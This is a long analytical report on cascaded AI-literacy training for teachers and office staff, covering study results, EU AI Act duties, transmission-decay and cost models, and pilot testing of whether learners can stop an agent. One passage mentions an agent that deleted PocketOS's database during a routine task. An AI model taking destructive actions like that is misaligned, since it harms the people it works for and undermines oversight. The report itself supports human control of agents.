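None of the published outlines for the Rwandan, Philippine, Hong Kong or Experience AI courses mentions practice in limiting an AI agent's access or stopping the agent. That omission may be reasonable in a course for 12-year-olds, but it is less reasonable in one for teachers, who already use AI to write to parents and may soon let an agent send the messages. An employer who adopts one of these courses for office staff would have to add all the training on overseeing agents.

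### What the knowledge tests found

Three recent studies measured what teachers learned from an AI course instead of relying only on how they felt about it. Of the 52 participants in the Hong Kong workshop, the 46 who attended both days took the same ten-question test before and after. Their average score rose from 57.0 to 71.5 percent, a gain of 0.60 SD.

| Question about | Correct before | Correct after |
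|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and image-generation tools | 63.0% | 87.0% |
| An image classifier that users train themselves | 56.5% | 80.4% |
| How the app-building software responds to events | 45.7% | 71.7% |
| PoseNet, a tool that tracks body position | 52.2% | 78.3% |
| The planning stage of the course's teaching method | 47.8% | 41.3% |
| The definition of generative AI | 34.8% | 32.6% |

Participants got much better at questions about the tools they had just used. They did not get better at picking out the correct definition of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, although some of those tools use it. After 14 hours with AI tools, two thirds still got the definition wrong. The two small declines could easily be due to chance.

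Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the workshop had no comparison group and that the second test came on the last afternoon. They also say the workshop increased confidence, but report confidence ratings only from after it.

Six of the participants were school students who plan to teach AI to younger children, so the workshop was the first step of a small cascade. Chan and colleagues suggest including practice teaching in a longer version. These six students would have been the obvious first group to try it.

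The second study, *Teacher training in the age of AI* (2026), followed a four-week online course in Germany worth 20 hours of professional training. The 291 teachers who took a knowledge test averaged 13.15 out of 30 before the course and 15.13 after it, a gain of 0.37 SD. Yet agreement with the statement "I feel well-prepared to integrate AI technologies into my teaching" rose by 1.65 SD among the 436 teachers who answered the attitude questions.

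These two gains are on different scales and concern different things. A teacher could be well prepared to plan lessons with a chatbot without knowing how machine learning works. The test also covered subjects that the course did not, such as predictive policing. Even so, the average teacher still got half the test wrong, while an organiser who had seen only the survey would have thought the course a great success. Teachers earned the certificate by attending a webinar, completing the core module and submitting a project, so it did not guarantee a good test score.

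After the German course, teachers agreed somewhat more strongly both that AI could help students and that AI in schools was more of a threat than an opportunity. The researchers suggest that the teachers may have become better at judging the risks. The survey results could equally mean that the teachers became more worried without becoming more accurate.

In both studies, some of the improvement may have come from taking the test twice or from hearing about AI elsewhere. The third study, *Fostering AI literacy in education*, covered 60 secondary school teachers in Italy and is stronger on this point because it had a control group. The trained teachers improved significantly in general AI knowledge and in telling AI tools from other software. They also became less anxious about using AI, but more aware of how complicated it would be to introduce.

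The three studies give good reason to think that a short course can teach teachers something about AI. But they report results only for the teachers who took the course, not for the pupils they went on to teach. A cascade's designer can use them to estimate roughly what the first tier might learn, but not how much of it reaches the next tier.

### Why organisers go ahead anyway

The organisers have sensible reasons for not waiting for better evidence. Pupils already use AI, and many of their teachers have had no training. Before Experience AI, Lee Siew Ling, a teacher in Malaysia, showed her pupils short videos because she had no proper materials and found the concepts too hard to explain. Schools like hers would not get training directly from AI researchers if they turned down an imperfect cascade.

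More than a million people have completed Elements of AI, a free online course from Finland that teaches them directly. Cascades can reach teachers who could not take such a course, and teach them in their own language. Experience AI's partners have helped to translate its materials into 19 languages and replace examples that would mean little to local pupils. Cynthia Breazeal, director of MIT RAISE, argues that AI education has to be "both global and local".

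These are good arguments for running a cascade, but they don't justify leaving the last tier untested. Experience AI already collects answers from nearly 24,000 pupils. It could replace one question that asks pupils whether they know more with one that has a right answer, such as whether a confident reply from a chatbot can be false. This would cost almost nothing and delay no lessons.

### What European law asks of employers

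Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act requires employers that develop AI systems or use them at work to support AI literacy, but they do not have to prove that anyone learned anything. From February 2025, they had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf.

An amendment weakened this duty in July 2026, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy for any individual. The European Commission had wanted to remove the duty on organisations, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in this softer form, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

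Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *AI literacy* that the law prescribes no standard course or certificate. It recommends that employers record what each course covered, how long it lasted and who took part, and that they check regularly whether the training met its goals. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm.

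*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, August 2026) concludes that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 calls for, and gives three reasons. Companies train people to be productive, while the law is about how systems fail and cause harm. Nobody has to check the quality of the courses on sale. Researchers developed the existing tests mostly for students and the general public, not for people at work.

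Velasco and colleagues propose matching both the training and the required evidence to the job. Everyone would get basic awareness training, people whose work requires AI would be trained on the systems they use, and only those who oversee high-risk systems would need a documented assessment of their competence. High-risk systems include those used in hiring or credit scoring, and the Act still requires trained operators and human oversight for them. People who use an ordinary office agent that sends email would probably fall into the middle group, for which the proposal would require only training records and a written explanation of why the training suits the role. Yet the agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing a routine task, so an employer should consider what an agent can delete or send as well as its legal category.

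They also advise against certificates in AI literacy for now, because without a validated test a certificate would only make an untested course look rigorous. Britain, by contrast, offers a government-backed digital badge for completing short courses, as part of a plan to train 10 million workers by 2030. The objection is fair for certificates that reward attendance, but less so for one that trainers earn by teaching in front of an assessor.

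An employer can therefore comply with Article 4 without finding out whether staff can stop an agent. But if an agent sent customers' private data to the wrong people, an attendance list would show only that the person supervising it had attended training. A dated record of that person stopping an agent in a test would be much better evidence of care.

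## Planning the number of tiers and testing the last one

An organiser needs to know how many people a cascade reaches and how many of them can pass the core test. An attendance list gives only the first number, but a small model can roughly estimate both in advance. The figures below are illustrative unless they come from a study, and anyone using the model should replace the illustrative ones with results from their own pilot.

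### Reach and accuracy

Reach depends on what share of the trainers at each tier go on to train others and how many people each of them teaches. Suppose experts train 250 master trainers, and 80 percent of them each run a course for 25 local trainers. Half of the local trainers then teach 40 final learners each.

250 × (0.8 × 25) × (0.5 × 40) = 100,000

If everyone had taught, the cascade would have reached 250,000. Assuming that half of the local trainers teach is moderate, since the share was 26 percent in the Scottish suicide prevention programme and 60 percent in the American disaster course.

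Accuracy depends on the number of handovers, or times one tier teaches the next. Let r be the share of learners who get a core item right when their trainer had it right. After n handovers, the share who have it right is r to the power n. If r is 0.8, that share is 80 percent after one handover, 64 after two, 51 after three and 41 after four.

Biologists use the same formula to study how traditions survive. In *One cultural parent makes no culture*, Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010) conclude that a skill will eventually die out if each learner copies only one randomly chosen teacher, because some copying always fails. They consider a fidelity of 0.9 rare in humans. Even birdsong, which is unusually accurate for animal learning, has an error rate of 15 to 25 percent per generation. A course with a manual and exercises should do better than everyday imitation, so 0.8 may be too low for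 a simple fact. The Ugandan results suggest it could be too high for a difficult skill.

These formulas also explain why cascades look so effective in reports. In the example, 3,200 of the 5,000 local trainers have the item right and 1,800 do not. Among the 100,000 final learners, 51,200 have it right and 48,800 do not. An organiser will want to report that the last tier multiplied the number of people who have the item right by 16, but it also multiplied the number who do not by about 27.

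### Correcting mistakes along the way

Now suppose that half of the people who lack the item at each tier get the right version from somewhere other than their trainer. The source could be a quiz that explains each answer, or an expert who joins the session by video. If q is the share of one tier who have the item right, the share in the next tier is:

q(next) = 0.8q + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8q) = 0.5 + 0.4q

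The experts start with q = 1, and q falls to 90, 86, 84 and 84 percent over the next four tiers. It levels off at 83 percent, where corrections restore as much as each handover loses.

Enquist and colleagues also give formulas for learning twice from the same person and for learning from two different people. The table applies them with r = 0.8.

| How each person learns the item | 1 handover | 2 | 3 | 4 | After very many |
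|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session with one trainer | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 0% |
| Two sessions with the same trainer | 96% | 92% | 88% | 85% | 0% |
| One session plus the correction channel | 90% | 86% | 84% | 84% | 83% |
| One session with each of two trainers | 96% | 95% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Over four handovers, a repeat session with the same trainer does about as well as the correction channel. But it cannot correct the trainer's own mistakes, so accuracy keeps falling as the chain gets longer.

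The figures for two trainers are probably too optimistic. They assume the trainers' mistakes are unrelated, but two people from the same trainers' course may have picked up the same mistake. Eriksson and Coultas, in *The advantage of multiple cultural parents in the cultural transmission of stories*, tested written and spoken stories and found that chains in which each person got the story from two people kept more of it than chains in which each person got it twice from one. However, the errors were not independent, and people tended to retain more from the first telling than from the second.

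A strong correction channel may also make the cascade unnecessary. If a quiz teaches the item to half of the people who lack it, giving it directly to final learners would teach about half of them without any trainers. An organiser should test the quiz alone on final learners before adding it to every tier.

Certification corrects the trainers but does not cover the final learners. If assessors caught every gap, each trainer would have the item right before teaching it, and 80 percent of final learners would get it right regardless of the number of tiers.

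### What the model leaves out

The basic formula assumes that every handover is equally lossy, that each person's loss is independent of the others', and that nobody learns from outside the cascade. None of these assumptions holds in real cascades. In the triclosan experiment, people lost most of the content at the first two positions. Staff also hear about AI from the news and friends, which can correct a trainer's mistake or introduce a new one.

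Losses of accuracy are not independent, because a trainer who has learned something wrong can pass it to a whole group. This doesn't necessarily change the average over thousands of trainers, but it makes results vary much more between small programmes and means an organiser has to test more people.

The model also covers only one item at a time, but learners have to pass all nine lines of the specimen core specification. If 80 percent passed each line and failures on different lines were unrelated, only 13 percent would pass everything. For 80 percent to pass the whole test, about 97.5 percent would have to pass each line. In practice the same people tend to fail several lines, so the overall pass rate will be higher than 13 percent, but 80 percent passing each line does not mean that 80 percent will pass overall.

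### One hundred thousand learners, three ways

An organiser wants to teach the core content to 100,000 office staff. They could use the three-tier cascade described above, have local facilitators play a recorded course to groups and stop it to run the exercises, or send everyone an online course directly. For this comparison, r is the share who can pass the whole core test after one handover, and it is again 0.8.

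| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Training a master trainer | $2,000 |
| Training a local trainer in the cascade | $200 |
| Preparing a facilitator to use recordings | $150 |
| Group session, per final learner | $15 |
| Producing the recordings or online course | $200,000 |
| Running the online course and its test, per person enrolled | $4 |
| Correction channel, per person at every tier | $5 |
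| Share of local trainers or facilitators who teach | 50% |
| Share who finish the online course alone | 40% |

The completion rate is close to that of the Indian students and charity workers who took a recorded course without a coach. The costs do not include the learners' working hours.

| Plan | Total cost | People who pass | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-tier cascade | $3.00 million | 51,200 | $59 |
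| Three-tier cascade with correction channel | $3.53 million | 84,400 | $42 |
| Recordings with local facilitators | $2.45 million | 80,000 | $31 |
| Online course alone | $0.60 million | 32,000 | $19 |
| Online course, then facilitators for everyone who has not passed | $2.13 million | 86,400 | $25 |

The correction channel adds half a million dollars to the cost of the cascade but lowers the cost per person who passes, because more people pass. When half the group in a session can't pass, each pass costs twice as much as each place in the session.

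The online course has the lowest cost per pass but leaves 68,000 people without the core content. If 90 percent finished it, as in the Indian health workers' trial, 72,000 would pass at about $8 each. But the assumed 80 percent pass rate among those who finish may be too optimistic for people who practise with nobody watching. If completion did not improve and only half of those who finished passed, the cost would rise to $30 per pass, and the course would no longer be cheaper than recordings with facilitators.

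In this example, the best plan is to offer the online course first and then send facilitators to those who have not passed, because facilitators then spend no time on people who already know the material. This works only if the organiser tests everyone who finishes the online course. Those who have not passed may also be harder to teach. If 60 percent of them passed after the group session instead of 80, the total would fall to 72,800 and each pass would cost $29.

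The figure for the recordings is calculated as if the experts taught the learners directly. That is reasonable for facts, but a facilitator who cannot correctly refuse an agent's action may not notice when a learner gets it wrong. If the facilitator counts as a full extra handover, 64,000 people pass at $38 each, still well below the cascade's $59.

A cascade could cost less per pass than recordings under other conditions. If the organiser needed recordings in ten languages at $200,000 each, local trainers could teach in their own languages, and r were 0.95, the cascade would cost $35 per pass and the recordings $45. The cascade does worst when trainers don't teach. If only 26 percent of them taught, as in Scotland, it would reach 52,000 people and cost $86 per pass.

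It is also worth checking whether each tier is needed. The 200 active master trainers in this plan teach only one course each. Ten experts running a course a week could teach all 5,000 local trainers in 20 weeks. Even if an expert cost $1,000 more per course than a master trainer, the total would fall to $2.70 million and the number who pass would rise to 64,000, or $42 each. Master trainers are much better value if they each teach ten courses instead of one. With only ten experts, some local trainers would wait nearly five months for their course, which is a serious drawback for facts about AI that change quickly.

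### How quickly a fact expires

Many AI courses would like to quote the "time horizons" published by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November.

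Suppose experts teach master trainers the current figure in January and the final learners hear it in June. If the trend continues, the true figure will have grown by:

2^(5 / 3.6) = 2.6

A learner who is told "27 hours" should be told "about 71 hours" instead. Every trainer may have repeated the January manual's figure perfectly, and a session checklist based on that manual would mark "27 hours" as correct.

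Teaching the growth rate as well would not have solved this. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors (2025) estimated the best models' time horizon at around 50 minutes, with a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. A trainer who projected these figures forward to November 2026 would have got about six hours instead of 27. METR changed its tasks in between, so the two measurements are not strictly comparable, but that change alone is unlikely to explain a more than fourfold difference.

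A time horizon estimate is uncertain even on the day it is published. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In January, METR (2026) described errors of about a factor of two in each direction as normal. The trend is steadier than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed it, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. If the doubling time is off by up to that much, a five-month-old figure would be too low by a factor of between 2.4 and 2.9.

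Most office staff do not need the number. "What agents can do changes within months, so check the date on anything you hear" is more useful and will stay accurate longer. People also tend to drop qualifications such as "half the time" and "as long as a skilled person takes", which leaves the false claim that "AI can work on its own for 27 hours".

If a course does need a changing figure, the organiser can calculate how long it will stay accurate enough to use. A figure that doubles every d months will be too low by a factor of f after d × log₂(f) months. An organiser willing to let the time horizon be too low by a factor of 1.5 would have to replace it every 2.1 months, and few cascades could reprint their manuals that often.

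### One page for every tier

Facts that go out of date should therefore sit on one central page that every tier consults, and the slides should give the page's address instead of the facts. A final learner who opens the page is one handover from the experts, however many tiers the course has. If someone checks the time horizon every month against a current source, the figure on the page will never be more than about 18 percent too low. But the page can only be as current as its source, and METR does not measure every new model.

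METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a good example of such a page. Its dated change log includes a March 2026 correction of a mistake that affected earlier measurements. In May 2026, METR added a warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. The page also lists recent models that have not been measured, so readers do not assume it is complete. It corrects common misunderstandings, starting with the idea that a time horizon is how long an agent can act alone.

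An entry for the hypothetical office course could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact | Our agent asks before emailing anyone outside the company but not before moving files. |
| Last checked | December 5, 2026, in the live product |
| Owner | The IT support lead, with a named deputy |
| Next check | January 5, 2027, or the day of any product update |
| Common wrong version | "The agent asks before it does anything." |
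| What to do if the page and the product differ | Believe the product, stop the exercise and phone the owner. |

A mistake on the page reaches everyone at once, so a second person should check each change in the product before it goes live. The owner should also email trainers when a change affects an exercise, because people forget to look at the page. The owner can use the visitor count to see whether trainers are looking. If 100 trainers taught last week and the page had 12 visits, most of them probably taught from memory. Where internet access is poor, the trainer can print the page on the morning of the session and leave the date on it.

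### Sampling by trainer

Most cascades could not afford to watch all 100,000 final learners stop an agent, but a random sample is enough to estimate how many can. If the learners were independent, a sample of 385 would give the pass rate to within five percentage points either way, with 95 percent confidence. This is the usual calculation for a survey:

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384.2, rounded up to 385

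Test results from learners who share a trainer are not independent. If one learner thinks you should phone IT before stopping the agent, the others may have heard the same thing. The intraclass correlation measures how alike their results are. At 0, they are no more alike than the results of learners with different trainers. At 1, a trainer's learners all pass or all fail, so testing a second one adds no information.

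The design effect is the number by which the organiser must multiply the sample to make up for this. With 10 learners from each trainer and an assumed correlation of 0.2, it is:

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The organiser therefore needs to test about 1,080 learners, 10 from each of 108 trainers. Testing more learners per trainer would add too little to justify the extra work, even though each trainer's learners are all in one place.

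| Learners tested per trainer | Design effect | Trainers needed | Learners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 385 | 385 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 139 | 695 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 108 | 1,080 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 93 | 1,860 |

Testing 20 learners per trainer instead of 10 means testing 780 more people but contacting only 15 fewer trainers. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, and a pilot will give a better estimate. Trainers who attended the same master trainer's course may also share mistakes, so the sample should include trainers from as many master trainers' courses as possible.

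The organiser should pick trainers at random from everyone who has taught, then pick learners at random from the attendance lists. If trainers nominated the learners, they would choose their best ones. The test should take place at least six weeks after the session and use the exercises from the core specification, with an assessor who did not teach the group. The organiser should report the pass rate both without the learners who don't turn up and with all of them counted as failures, because learners who have forgotten the material have a good reason to stay away.

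If each test takes 20 minutes, 1,080 tests need 360 hours of assessors' time, or nine working weeks for one person. At $40 an hour, that is $14,400, less than 1 percent of the cost of the recorded course. Assessors can watch most tests by screen sharing, which avoids travel costs.

### When to continue, repair or stop

The organiser should run a pilot before expanding, and decide in advance how to act on each possible result. Medical researchers often do this with a traffic-light system. Avery, Williamson and colleagues (2017), in *Informing efficient randomised controlled trials*, recommend agreeing the criteria with the funder before a trial starts. They warn that piloting only at familiar, enthusiastic sites can make a trial look easier than it will be elsewhere. A cascade pilot should therefore include some offices whose managers did not volunteer.

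The following thresholds are illustrative.

| Measure | Continue | Repair, then test again | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners who pass the whole core test | 75% or more | 51–74% | 50% or less |
| Learners who stop the agent before contacting anyone | 90% or more | 81–89% | 80% or less |
| Learners who present a forecast of catastrophe as settled | 5% or less | 6–14% | 15% or more |
| Local trainers who have taught within three months | 50% or more | 26–49% | 25% or less |

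The decision follows the worst result, as Lewis, Bromley and colleagues (2021) propose in *Determining sample size for progression criteria for pragmatic pilot RCTs*. A high pass rate among learners does not help if three quarters of the trainers never teach. In this case, stopping means that nobody runs new sessions until the organiser has changed the design, and experts offer the affected learners another session.

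Lewis and colleagues also calculate how many people a pilot needs. Thirty-four independent people are enough to tell a true pass rate of 75 percent from one of 50 percent. The organiser would continue if 26 or more passed and stop if 17 or fewer did. Telling 90 percent from 80 percent requires 119 independent people. With 10 learners per trainer and the design effect of 2.8, that number rises to 334 learners, so a pilot with 34 trainers and 340 learners would be large enough for the first two measures.

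The worst-result rule is harder to satisfy when there are many measures. With a sample of 34, a programme with a true rate of 75 percent has a 90 percent chance of ruling out the stop zone. If the organiser applied the rule separately to all nine core lines, and the results were independent, the chance of ruling it out on every line would be only 39 percent. It is better to base decisions on a few important measures and use the other lines to find what needs repair.

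If too few learners in a pilot meet the standard for stopping an agent, the organiser should not lower the standard. Medical trials sometimes do change a target after a disappointing pilot. In a British trial of weight-loss surgery, fewer patients than expected agreed to take part, so the team lowered its recruitment forecast and went ahead. That makes sense when the shortage only means that a trial will take longer.

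### Finding the fault

To find which handover needs repair, the organiser can give every tier the same test and divide each tier's pass rate by that of the tier above. Suppose the pass rates are 95 percent for the master trainers who taught, 90 percent for the local trainers who taught, and 63 percent for the final learners. Then r is 90/95, or about 0.95, for the handover to local trainers and 63/90, or 0.7, for the handover to final learners. Most of the local trainers know the material, so the organiser should look at the final sessions, where the exercise may be missing or too short. These measured values of r can replace the assumed 0.8 in the plan. If some learners picked up the right version elsewhere, the handover was worse than its r suggests.

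An average can also hide a few trainers whose groups do very badly. Ten learners are too few to estimate one trainer's pass rate precisely, but a small sample can still sort trainers into broad classes. Olives, Valadez and colleagues (2012), in *Multiple Category-Lot Quality Assurance Sampling*, tested this approach by classifying schools by their rate of a parasitic worm infection. They sampled 15 children at each school and called the rate low if no more than one child was infected, high if eight or more were, and moderate otherwise. Across four studies covering 388 East African schools, these classifications agreed closely with those from the full samples. Agreement was much weaker in one study, where many schools lay near the boundary between two classes.

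The exercise on stopping an agent could use the same cut-offs. A trainer with at most one failure among 15 learners keeps teaching, one with two to seven gets coaching, and one with eight or more stops teaching until an assessor has watched another session. A trainer whose true failure rate is about 12 percent could easily fall into either of the first two groups, so coaching should not count as a punishment. The assessor can stop testing once the remaining learners can't change the result. For example, if the first eight learners all fail by emailing IT while the agent is still running, the assessor can phone the trainer without testing the other seven.
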